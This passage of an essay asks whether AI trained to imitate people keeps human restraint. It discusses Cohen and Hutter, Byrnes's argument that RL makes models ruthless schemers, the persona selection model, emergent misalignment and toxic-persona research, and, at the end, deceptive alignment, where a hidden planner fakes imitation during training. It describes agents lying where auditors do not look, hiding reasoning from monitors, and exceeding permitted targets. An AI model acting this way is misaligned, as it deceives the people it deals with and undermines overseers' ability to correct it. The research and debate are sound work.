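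Cohen and Hutter object that simulating people requires only the reasoning people do, which is fairly good, a bit lazy and far from exhaustive. They see no reason why predicting events on Earth would require a reasoner that considers using every resource it could ever reach.

They also argue that a plan computed inside the imitator isn't automatically carried out. A planning subroutine takes a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. If the goal is to manufacture computers and the actions are keystrokes that send emails and move money, it returns a sequence of keystrokes. No computers get made unless something enters them. The subroutine's only direct effect is to write values to a computer's memory. To take control, it would have to plan which values to write based on their effects on the world, and imitating a person's planning never requires that.

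This reply works well against a subroutine that breaks out and pursues its own goal, but less well when the plan is the imitator's intended output. The purchasing agent has a real email account. If it predicts a buyer's next message by working out a negotiating plan, it carries out a step of that plan when it sends the message. If the planner looks further ahead than the buyer did, or gives less weight to the supplier's interests, this affects the supplier even though nothing has escaped the imitation process. Whether the planner differs from the buyer in these ways depends on the kind of planning it learned from the training data.

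A reasoner could also arise with accurate prediction itself as its goal. Good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to think about, so the imitator might develop a part that makes those decisions in order to predict well. That part might then conclude that controlling the world would help it predict. Cohen and Hutter trace this argument to a 2008 post by Yudkowsky.

Cohen and Hutter answer that during training, this part gets evidence that its choices affect the computation and then the prediction, but no evidence that they affect anything else. It can therefore explain everything it has observed with a model in which its choices matter only inside the computation. A model in which they also change events on Earth is more complex, because it has to describe effects that the part has never observed, so a preference for simplicity favors the first model, which is harmless. Cohen and Hutter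 resist a simplicity argument elsewhere, but the two positions are compatible because each depends on what the data have ruled out.

### How much evidence overcomes a simpler rival?

Bayes' rule shows how simplicity and evidence trade off. Suppose a learner has two candidate models of a buyer, one that plans with human limits and one that plans without them, and the unlimited planner is 20 bits simpler. Under the usual convention, each extra bit of complexity halves a model's starting probability, so before the learner sees any data, the unlimited planner is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as probable as the limited one.

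The data then multiply these odds:

final odds = starting odds × (probability of the data under one model ÷ probability under the other)

Now suppose the buyer could gain by deceiving a supplier but refuses to. If the human model assigns that refusal a probability of 98% and the unlimited planner assigns it 9.8%, the refusal is ten times as likely under the human model. Six such refusals multiply the odds in favor of the human model by a million, which makes the two models almost equally likely. After seven refusals, the odds favor the human model by nearly 10 to 1, and after twelve, by about 950,000 to 1.

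Occasional misconduct wouldn't change the result. In the purchasing logs, 980 buyers refused to deceive a supplier and 20 did deceive one. With the same probabilities, each deception favors the unlimited planner by about 45 to 1, so all 20 together favor it by roughly 10³³ to 1. The refusals favor the human model by 10⁹⁸⁰ to 1. A starting advantage of a million to one, or even many times that, is negligible by comparison. If the data contain many occasions like these, Cohen and Hutter are right that the unlimited planner has no chance.

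An occasion changes the odds only if the two models predict different behavior. Suppose the logs also cover 10,000 office workers who never tried to take over their companies. If they had no workable way to do it, an unlimited planner in the same job wouldn't have tried either, so each case multiplies the odds by 1. The odds stay at 1,048,576 to 1 in favor of the unlimited planner, however many such workers the logs include.

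The 20-bit figure is invented, and the advantage could be smaller or belong to the human model instead, as Cohen and Hutter's point about describing people only once suggests. But where the data don't favor either model, the one that started with the advantage keeps it.

Ordinary life supplies a lot of evidence that people are not tireless planners with unlimited ambition, even if nobody in the data ever had a chance to seize power. People go home at five, take up gardening and leave money in accounts that pay no interest. A planner with human abilities and unlimited ambition would spend many of those evenings acquiring more money and influence.

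Everyday human behavior, such as going home at five, is much weaker evidence against a planner with ordinary human energy and no scruples, or one whose ambitions grow as its opportunities do. Such a planner might also go home at five when staying late would gain it little. To tell it apart from a person with firm limits, the learner needs records of people who knew they could make a large gain without being caught. Successful people have had more of these chances than most, so their conduct is especially informative, but there is seldom a written record of a chance that somebody passed up.

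## The view that copied restraint fails once AI exceeds human skill

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn much as brains do, agrees with Cohen and Hutter that imitation passes on people's decency. But he expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to be ruthless. He thinks it would lie, cheat and steal whenever that helped it, and wouldn't care whether anyone lived or died. Byrnes argues that an AI can't get far beyond what people already know by imitating them, only by searching for whatever works. On this view, the amount of restraint in the training data hardly matters, because the restraint won't last.

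### Two sources of ability

When an AI takes a step in a skillful plan, something other than chance must explain the choice. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes writes that for current language models, 99% of the explanation is that a person would write the same thing in similar circumstances. Pre-training directly copies people's words, and the model also picks up the desires and habits behind them.

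He supports the 99% by guessing how likely a model would be to produce a difficult proof on request at each stage of training. Before training, the probability might be 10⁻⁵⁰. Pre-training might raise it to 0.1%, RL on human or AI ratings to 1%, and RL on automatically checked answers to 30%. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pre-training supplies about 156 bits and the two kinds of RL together about 8, so pre-training accounts for 95% of the total. But many of the 156 bits presumably go toward writing coherent sentences and notation. A mathematician who wants the proof may care more that RL raised the success rate from 0.1% to 30%.

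Byrnes calls the other source of ability consequentialism. The AI has a goal for the future and searches for actions that achieve it, as RL agents and planning programs do. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that such algorithms pursue even harmless-sounding goals ruthlessly. For example, "it's good if the human is happy" would lead the AI to make the human's happiness as certain as possible, perhaps by drugging them, and "it's bad to lie" would become "it's bad to get caught lying".

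Suppose the manufacturer in the purchasing example scores its agent on price and subtracts points whenever an auditor catches a lie. This lowers the expected score for lying only in proportion to the chance of discovery, so honesty isn't the side constraint the firm may think it is. An agent that searches well will learn to tell lies where auditors don't look.

### Three stages of training

Language models now get both kinds of training, and Byrnes illustrates the result with three pie charts. He divides a model's behavior into niceness that stays nice, niceness that turns into betrayal when an opportunity arises, and everything else, such as incoherent or grumpy output. With invented numbers, his picture looks like this:

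| Stage | Nice and stays nice | Nice until betrayal pays | Incoherent or grumpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 40% | 4% | 56% |
| After RL on ratings | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| After RL on checked results | 75% | 25% | 0% |

Genuine niceness starts out more common than feigned niceness, in this example by ten to one, because most people who write kindly on the internet aren't plotting anything. Raters then remove incoherent output, but the ratio doesn't change because the two kinds of niceness look the same until there is an opportunity to act on a plot. Reinforcement learning on checked results rewards success however the model achieves it. Lying sometimes succeeds, so the ratio falls, in this example to three to one.

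Byrnes bases the third chart on both his general argument about search and reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than their predecessors. He grants that some early training environments had bugs that let models win by cheating, and that developers would presumably fix them. He thinks developers make models more competent at the expense of more scheming, and says he doesn't know whether they can reduce that added scheming to zero. He therefore predicts only the direction of the change, which could be small.

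### The either-or argument

Byrnes then argues that superintelligence will be ruthless whichever way it arrives:

1. Language models may go on getting their abilities mainly from imitation. Then they will never work things out far beyond human data, and superintelligence will have to come from some other kind of AI, which gets its power from consequentialism.
2. Alternatively, someone may find a way to take language models far beyond human data. The only way to do that is to give them the full power of consequentialism.

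He expected the first. His evidence that consequentialism can go so far is human history. People have had much the same brains since the Stone Age, yet they invented language, science and industry without outside training data.

One commenter asked why imitation and consequentialism should be the only options. Byrnes replied that conventional programming can also do impressive things, but he didn't think it could reach superintelligence. If another approach plausibly could, he would expect many people to be working on it and would expect to have heard of it. This is a fairly weak reason to rule out methods nobody has invented, particularly because Byrnes himself expects a kind of AI that hasn't been invented yet. Another commenter pointed out that people learn a lot just by noticing what surprises them, which is neither copying nor obviously a dangerous pursuit of goals.

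### Models in a sealed box

In the comments, Byrnes offered a thought experiment to show how far beyond human data he meant. Developers put millions of language models in a sealed box containing a virtual world, leave them for the equivalent of thousands of years, and then open it. Would the models have made progress comparable to humanity's since 30,000 BC? Byrnes thinks this is impossible for language models as we know them. His argument runs as follows:

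1. The models have to store what they discover. They could keep textbooks on every new field in their prompts, but language models cope badly with a mass of unfamiliar, interlocking ideas that their weights don't already contain.
2. So the weights have to change, and something has to decide which new ideas to train on.
3. If the models keep whatever seems right to them, they will sometimes train on their own mistakes, become more confident in them, and build on them in the next round.
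4. The selection therefore has to depend on some test of what works, which amounts to an objective that the models learn to maximize.
5. As the centuries pass, the models learn more and more from this objective, and the influence of the original human text fades.

The third step resembles the way errors compound in a model trained to imitate drivers. If each step in a line of research has a 1% chance of adding an unnoticed mistake, only about 5% of lines are free of such mistakes after 300 steps. Human researchers make mistakes too, but they find many of them when experiments fail or bridges collapse. This kind of correction doesn't require indifference to other people, so Byrnes's argument also depends on the claim that a model shaped by such tests for long enough stops caring about anything else.

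Byrnes illustrates the first step with linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices and vectors. He doubts that a model trained before the subject existed could answer tricky questions about it from notes in its prompt. A commenter wondered whether clever adults who forgot everything after an hour could still invent arbitrary things if they took obsessive notes. Byrnes answered that becoming familiar with so many connected concepts takes much more than an hour, so none of these people would ever get far enough to add anything, no matter how many of them there were or how good their notes were.

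### Whether an imitator that keeps learning is still an imitator

The same commenter objected that people would do well in the box, so a faithful imitator of people would too. If language models would fail there, they are bad at imitating people, which is not an objection to imitation itself.

Byrnes replied with the example of an imaginary student called Joe. He argued that a language model can imitate Joe both before and after he spends a month learning category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but can't imitate how Joe learns in a way that carries over to a subject missing from its training data. Given the diaries of 1,000 people learning category theory, a model would learn category theory and the mistakes beginners make, but not the general skill of making sense of something new. Byrnes compared the problem to copying AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games by playing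 against itself. A program that imitated its moves could play as well as AlphaZero did at the time, but wouldn't learn how to improve as AlphaZero did. Byrnes had already argued about this at length with Cole Wyeth, the defender of imitation, and neither had persuaded the other.

The commenter is right under the definition that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use, because a demonstrator's actions can depend on the whole past. A person who has spent ten years developing a new science acts differently because of those years, and a perfect imitator would have to do the same, so learning is part of what it copies. Byrnes's point is about what training can achieve. No dataset shows how people behave after centuries of discoveries that nobody has made, so the imitator would have to extrapolate.

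How the imitator's weights are updated matters more than what the training is called. If the imitator keeps the ideas it predicts a careful human scientist would keep, it is still copying human judgment, though less and less directly. If it keeps whatever raises a score, the new training is RL, which favors high-scoring behavior with or without human scruples. A real system would probably do some of each. Byrnes argues, informally and without proof, that the first method drifts into nonsense unless it relies on the second.

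### Planning with human motives

Most people are not ruthless, even though they plan and have built a civilization by planning. A commenter asked why an AI couldn't also plan without being ruthless. Byrnes accepts that the human example shows this is probably possible. Evolution gave humans social instincts, and he is trying to work out how to write something similar into an AI's reward function. He thinks nobody yet knows how.

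Imitation might make that unnecessary. If a language model has already picked up something like human social motives, it could use them to guide what it learns next, as people do. One commenter thought that training a good character into a model, and continuing that training as it learned, was more than 50% likely to produce AIs that are simply nice. People interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values. They also tend to notice when achieving a smaller goal has meant losing something they care about.

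Continued character training would at least address dilution. If a model in the box takes in as much new material every century as its original training data contained, human text makes up only 3% of the total after 3,000 years. But if a tenth of every update is character training, its share never falls below about a tenth. It is unclear whether that tenth would be enough to maintain the model's character when the other nine-tenths reward behavior that conflicts with it.

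Another commenter doubted that the two would conflict much. He said that if he only pretended to care about his friends and exploited them whenever he could get away with it, he would do very badly in the long run, because people are good at reading each other. He added that AI developers can watch everything a model does and look at its internal workings. Byrnes answered that a ruthless agent can copy any strategy that works for an honest one, including years of apparently sincere friendship. So selection should at best be neutral between them, and he thinks it is much more likely to favor the ruthless agent. He also thinks keeping up a pretense takes little mental effort, much like discussing a television character and then the actor.

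In the three-stage picture, a language model starts with far more real niceness than fake, and training that favored neither would preserve that ratio. Byrnes's conclusion therefore holds only if training actively favors ruthlessness. That is plausible when graders reward results and can't see how the model got them, but less so when they can. Byrnes assumes that developers can't read the model's thoughts. If they could, he expects that they would find scheming, and that training against it would mostly teach the model to hide its thoughts.

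### The mathematical results of 2026

In February 2026 Byrnes wrote that the language models of that time couldn't invent new scientific paradigms as humans do. On October 6 OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to do it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called the construction "alien craziness". Another result is a method for multiplying matrices that is faster than any earlier one and uses a completely different approach.

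Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a general form of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 23 Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's VP≠VNP conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

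People were sometimes close behind the AI. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to release a milestone result when they heard rumors of the AI proof. Moshkovitz suspects that there is a more natural proof that uses a code people already know. Still, a system that could only rearrange human work would probably not produce hundreds of such results at once, or a construction that an expert finds alien.

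OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) attributes the October results to an "internal frontier model" but doesn't describe its training, so it is unclear how much of this came from imitation. It links to the company's September announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the model behind that solution "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

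OpenAI has published more about Astra. An early version of it had already produced the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model. So Astra's training included both imitation and reinforcement learning, but these documents don't show how much each contributed to the mathematics. The stronger internal model and Anthropic's models were presumably trained with a similar mixture.

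Descriptions of an earlier model show how easily people can credit either source. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, called it "a next-word prediction machine". When Scientific American asked his colleagues how they had trained it, they talked about reinforcement learning and letting the model think for hours. Both descriptions can be true, because a language model produces its answer one token at a time however it was trained.

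The 2026 results weaken the first half of Byrnes's either-or argument, which holds that language models stay close to human data and that a different kind of AI has to overtake them. Language models went well past what people had managed on some very hard problems. If those gains came mostly from imitation, as his 99% figure would suggest, then imitation can take models much further than he thought, and they may acquire human decency along with the skill. If the gains came mostly from RL, the second half of his argument applies, which predicts that the models are becoming ruthless. The results don't refute that half, because they don't show that a language model can get this far without consequentialist search.

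Byrnes is right that nobody has run the sealed-box experiment. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, and OpenAI estimates the average computing effort at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The models started from everything mathematicians had already written. After the November results, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) noted that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Models in the box would have to choose their own problems for centuries and learn from the answers. One very large advance beyond human knowledge is evidence that many more may be possible, but Byrnes's objection was about what happens to the models' weights along the way.

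Mathematics also suits the box unusually well because a proof checker can reject false results without human help, so errors need not compound, although it can't identify which true results are valuable. A model trained to satisfy a checker searches for whatever works, but it searches mostly among symbols. Byrnes himself is happy for ruthless planners to play chess and design chips. A brilliant proof is therefore little evidence of how the same model would treat a supplier or a supervisor.

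Tests of conduct give more direct evidence on that. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it improved Astra's alignment through changes ranging from the mix of pre-training data to the grading during RL. On this measure, the more capable model showed more restraint, the opposite of what the third pie chart would suggest if nothing else had changed. But Byrnes expects a clever schemer to work out what its examiners are looking for, and the internal model that produced the October proofs is more capable than either model tested here.

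Byrnes named three developments that would confuse him, though not necessarily persuade him. He would definitely be confused if a model skipped pre-training, learned only by RL on checked results, and was not ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model was not ruthless even after so much RL that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. He might be confused if RL began to produce results that the base model would essentially never reach, with a probability of something like 10⁻¹⁰⁰, however cleverly anyone sampled from it. The Unique Games proof could be a result of this third kind, but checking would require access to the base model behind it. Even then, the result would trouble Byrnes only if the finished model were also decent, which is hard to establish if the model may detect when people are watching.

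## Whether a network that predicts restrained people is itself restrained

An AI purchasing agent that never lies to a supplier consists of a neural network and a character. The network is a set of numbers that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. The character is the honest buyer who seems to be writing the emails. Tests of conduct measure the character's behavior, but the same network can write as a dishonest buyer, and does so when the thread already contains a false quote. The agent's behavior in untested situations therefore depends partly on whether the network has aims separate from those of its characters.

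### Predicting a person and being one

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that next-token training demands more than human ability. He imagined a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The page's writer could pick 53 and 61 and multiply them to get 3,233, but a model reading from left to right sees 3,233 first and has to factor it to predict the primes. When the primes are large, factoring their product is extremely hard, even though multiplying them is still easy. Yudkowsky used the example to show that text can be much harder to predict than to write, though he didn't expect GPTs (OpenAI's language models) to manage the factoring.

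Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, which perhaps nobody could have predicted. A person can spend an hour on a rap verse, while the model has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps.

Human errors are another example. A buyer may add up an invoice wrongly by accident, but a model needs information about how this buyer tends to go wrong to predict the mistake, and the right total helps too. Yudkowsky compared such a model to an actress who works out which mistakes her character would make and then makes them on stage, though she needn't be as error-prone as the character. He concluded that because predicting people is different from being a person, and harder, it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as people do.

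The argument also applies to restraint. An honest buyer may never notice that a false quote would save $40,000. But a model that has to predict which of the 1,000 buyers will bluff, and when, will be more accurate if it can identify such opportunities. So the network may be very good at identifying profitable lies even when the character it writes tells none of them.

One commenter on the post agreed that the network is trained on a prediction task, but objected that this doesn't make the network itself a predictor, the term used in the title. Another pointed out that practically every task allows better-than-human performance, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. Training on such a task still favors improvement after the network reaches human level, but this doesn't show how the network solves the task or whether its solution has goals.

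Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues against the claim that AI is only a "stochastic parrot", using an analogy that also applies here. Evolution shaped human brains for reproduction, and on one influential theory they learn by constantly predicting what the senses will report next. But someone doing arithmetic is thinking about neither reproduction nor prediction, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy even though evolution shaped his brain for reproduction. By the same reasoning, a network trained to predict need not have accurate prediction as its goal. The analogy is not entirely reassuring, because the monk also shows that a training process can produce aims it never selected for.

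Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes thinks today's language models pick up people's desires and habits along with their words. Yudkowsky's examples are good evidence that the network can know more than its characters do, but that knowledge becomes dangerous only if something in the system uses it for ends the character doesn't share.

### What might stand behind the character

According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, pre-training gives the network a range of possible characters for the Assistant, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. Each post-training example is then evidence about which of them is speaking. If the Assistant answers a question patiently, patient characters become more probable and irritable ones less so. If this is right, one can predict the effect of training on an answer by asking what sort of person would have given it.

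Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete this account is, and they describe a range of views about what else the network contains.

The shoggoth, a tentacled monster that has become a popular image for language models, represents one extreme view. On this view, the network is an agent with alien goals that plays the Assistant because doing so is useful. The Assistant's restraint would be part of that role, and the network could abandon the role in a sufficiently unusual situation.

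At the other extreme, the network resembles an operating system running a simulation. It has no goals, before or after post-training, and does not manipulate the Assistant. Anything that looks like planning is done by the simulated character, so if that character were restrained, the system would be too.

An intermediate possibility is that post-training might add a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. The user is deceived either way, but in the second case no character has lied. Similarly, a firm's rewards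 could train its purchasing agent to switch to a sincere but badly informed buyer whenever ignorance helps the negotiation.

A network might also simulate a story in which a helpful assistant slowly becomes corrupt. The assistant has no such plan at the start, so examining its intentions then wouldn't reveal that it would become corrupt.

Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to think that the characters account for most of the planning. The first is that post-training may teach little that is fundamentally new. The second is that a network that can already simulate people with all sorts of goals can easily fit the new training by adjusting one of those simulated people. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers instead of starting again.

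Neither reason is guaranteed to hold as training grows. Networks that started from random numbers have learned superhuman chess and Go through RL with no human examples, so their skill can't have come from a simulated person. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give goals that don't come from a simulated person more opportunity to form. But they didn't notice their account becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training expanded a great deal.

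A small observation counts against the shoggoth, the idea that an agent with strong goals of its own lies behind the model's human-like character. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were a line of data in a programming notebook, instead of writing a poem. Such an agent might have done something more purposeful, although one waiting for an opportunity could have written the same code.

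### The coin-flip test

Marks and colleagues also looked for the Assistant's preferences in text written from the user's side of the conversation. They wrote a message in which a user offers the model two tasks and says that a coin flip will decide between them. In one example, heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message stopped after the words "came up", so the next word would still be the user's.

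Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The researchers paired each of five tasks that the model prefers with each of five that it avoids, and tested each pair with heads assigned to one task and then the other, making 50 versions. The finished model systematically favored the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on 400 versions of models from three openly released families, with up to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Nguyen measured the probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one, so a fair coin scores zero. Base models scored close to zero. Most finished models favored the harmless task, and larger models generally favored it more strongly, although one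 small Gemma model slightly favored the harmful one.

Safety training contains many harmful requests paired with refusals, so a model that learned about users from it should expect more harmful requests. This makes the effect hard to explain as a learned expectation that users make harmless requests. The size of the effect also followed the Assistant's own preferences. Nguyen asked the models directly which task in each pair they would rather do, and the harmful tasks they disliked most tended to bias the coin flip most.

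Copies of OLMo, another open model, are available from each stage of its training. The effect was small in the base model, at 0.10, and stayed small after supervised fine-tuning. It rose to 0.40 after preference tuning on chat answers. A related model, tuned on preferences about the quality of reasoning, never developed the effect. This suggests that the effect came from training on how an assistant should behave.

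Nguyen also read provisional predictions from the intermediate layers of the OLMo base model. There, the lean toward the harmless task reached 0.31 before the last layers mostly cancelled it. Supervised fine-tuning erased this internal lean, and preference tuning produced a stronger one that remained in the output. Plain imitation may therefore have given the network some preference for harmless outcomes that was mostly absent from its predictions about a coin. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one model and an indirect way of reading it.

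The test is evidence against the strictest version of the simulator view, because a neutral predictor would treat the coin as fair. It doesn't determine which other explanation is right. A shoggoth that shared the Assistant's preferences would skew the coin in the Assistant's favor, and so would a network that had learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. Marks and colleagues suggest that a simulator could do this too, if the Assistant's traits leaked into the other characters. Nguyen's results don't settle whether those traits have leaked or the predictor itself has acquired a preference. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that the network's internal representations distinguish the Assistant from other characters, which is also consistent with both possibilities.

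This result is mildly encouraging about restraint, because the network's preference for harmless tasks affects the lines it writes for the user as well as the Assistant's. But biasing an imaginary coin flip requires no planning or sacrifice, so the test can't show what the network would do if harm brought a large gain.

Fiction is a harder test because a role may call for ruthlessness. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stopped 40 books and scripts partway through and had six language models play the characters from there. At 3,846 decisions, it compared the character's action with the model's action when the character's personality and goals were removed but the name, location and factual memories were kept. It graded each action on a five-step scale, from giving way to crossing a line by means such as force, theft or deception.

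In about three decisions in four, the model's default was something the character would accept. Where they differed, the model was usually more cautious. In about one decision in six, it held back where the character would have pressed on. The characters achieved a goal in only seven of the 240 replayed stories. Most often they kept their goals, avoided anything irreversible and waited.

But when a role called for crossing a line, five of the six models did so about four times in five. The Assistant's caution affects the other characters a model plays, but it doesn't reliably stop a ruthless one. Stealing from a fictional character hurts nobody, so this is partly competent acting. It would matter more if an AI purchasing agent slipped into such a role while it had access to a real email account.

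### How narrow training can change the character

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of training could bring out a very different character in a model. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for insecure code. Afterwards the model gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

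*Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that two comparison models did not change in this way. One learned to write secure code. The other learned from insecure code, but its users gave a legitimate educational reason for wanting it. Learning to write insecure code was evidently not enough to make a model malicious, and it mattered what the code implied about its writer.

The persona selection model explains this. Suppose a network initially assigns a well-meaning assistant 999 times the probability of a malicious one. Suppose a malicious assistant would put a security hole in the code half the time, and a well-meaning one would do so by accident 1% of the time. Each unrequested hole then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. After two examples the malicious assistant is 2.5 times as likely as the well-meaning one, and after three it is 125 times as likely. If the user asks for insecure code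 for a class, both assistants would supply it, say 95% of the time, so the odds stay at 999 to 1 against malice however many examples there are.

The arithmetic implies that 6,000 examples would leave no doubt about malice, but the real model gave alarming answers to only a minority of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that the original rate was 20% on eight questions chosen for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. A malicious person might answer most questions normally, or the training might also have made a merely sarcastic character more likely. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character accounts for everything the trained model does.

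The educational model's good behavior also had limits. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that it still wrote insecure code at about the usual rate. When researchers told it they were teaching a cybersecurity class, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions a small fraction of the time. The educational excuse had linked the misaligned behavior to a particular context without fully removing it.

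#### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the character inside the network. They first produced the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

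Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into millions of features, many of which a person can interpret. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity on part of its pre-training data, then looked for features that had become more active after the bad training. Ten of these strongly controlled misalignment, and the most effective was the one they named the "toxic persona". Turning it up made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Marks and colleagues note that in pre-training text, this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

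The finding fits the idea that the bad training selected a character the network had already learned. Wang and colleagues found further support using reinforcement learning. They rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. Such rewards give a model far less information than a full set of written examples, but o3-mini still became broadly misaligned, and in its written reasoning it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

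*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Amplifying a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. A search of a million web documents for the source of these features repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Nguyen also ran the coin test on models that other researchers had fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless user messages answered with bad advice. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training on either risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice turned a slight lean toward the harmless task into a lean toward the harmful one. In a larger Qwen model, it reduced the lean toward the harmless task from 0.62 to about 0.11. Whatever spread from the Assistant into the user's lines can apparently be malicious too.

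#### Replications and challenges in 2026

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, and susceptibility tended to rise with size. Models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. The effect is therefore easier to prevent than it first seemed, though its link with size suggests frontier models may be more susceptible.

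Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that an evil character takes over a fine-tuned model in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original network's internal representation. The closer a question was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and data. Models that were only told to act evil did not show this pattern.

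The effect also depended on presentation, falling by 52.5% on average when Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code or bad code as advice. They found no single internal direction for misalignment that worked across all datasets. When they took the direction from a model trained on insecure code and suppressed it in a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned.

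These results are strong evidence against a single bad character that takes over in every context. They are weaker evidence against the persona selection model, which allows the character to vary with context. Under that model, training could make a network's Assistant give terrible medical advice without much changing how it writes poetry. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises another possibility, that harmful training damages the network's ability to keep characters distinct and stable, and proposes experiments that could distinguish this from a shift toward a worse character.

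As of November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still described the cause of misalignment after narrow fine-tuning as an open question, because researchers had supported each explanation with different models and data. It also cites earlier evidence that the type of misalignment depends on the fine-tuning data. Insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while wrong advice produces models that make directly harmful recommendations. Changing how pre-training text portrays AI doesn't seem to prevent the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that models from all four pre-training mixtures in one study became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

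A network trained on human writing has learned to write as reckless and cruel people as well as scrupulous ones, and a few thousand examples can sometimes change which of them it imitates. This can happen without an alien agent behind the character. Restraint that a model has copied from people can therefore be genuine, in the sense that nothing is faking it, and still be easy to displace.

### A hidden agent that imitates only during training

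A more worrying possibility is that some part of the network is faking restraint. One example is the attention-directing part described earlier, which would control the world in order to predict better. Cohen and Hutter replied that this part has only ever seen its choices affect a computation.

One objection is that a network that predicts people well must already have a good model of Earth, including the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter answer that this model would cover what each part of the network actually does. For a part to plan, the model would also need to include what would happen if that part did something else, and that link has to be added. The network wouldn't find the link by accident, because engineers build computers so that a calculation normally affects nothing outside until it finishes. This is a good reply for pre-training, where the network's predictions don't affect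 the text it receives.

The argument from deceptive alignment gives the hidden part a goal of its own and a reason to wait. Cohen and Hutter adapt it from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues:

1. A planner with some goal forms inside the network.
2. It works out that it is in training, and that training changes networks which predict badly.
3. To protect its goal from being changed, it lets the network imitate people accurately.
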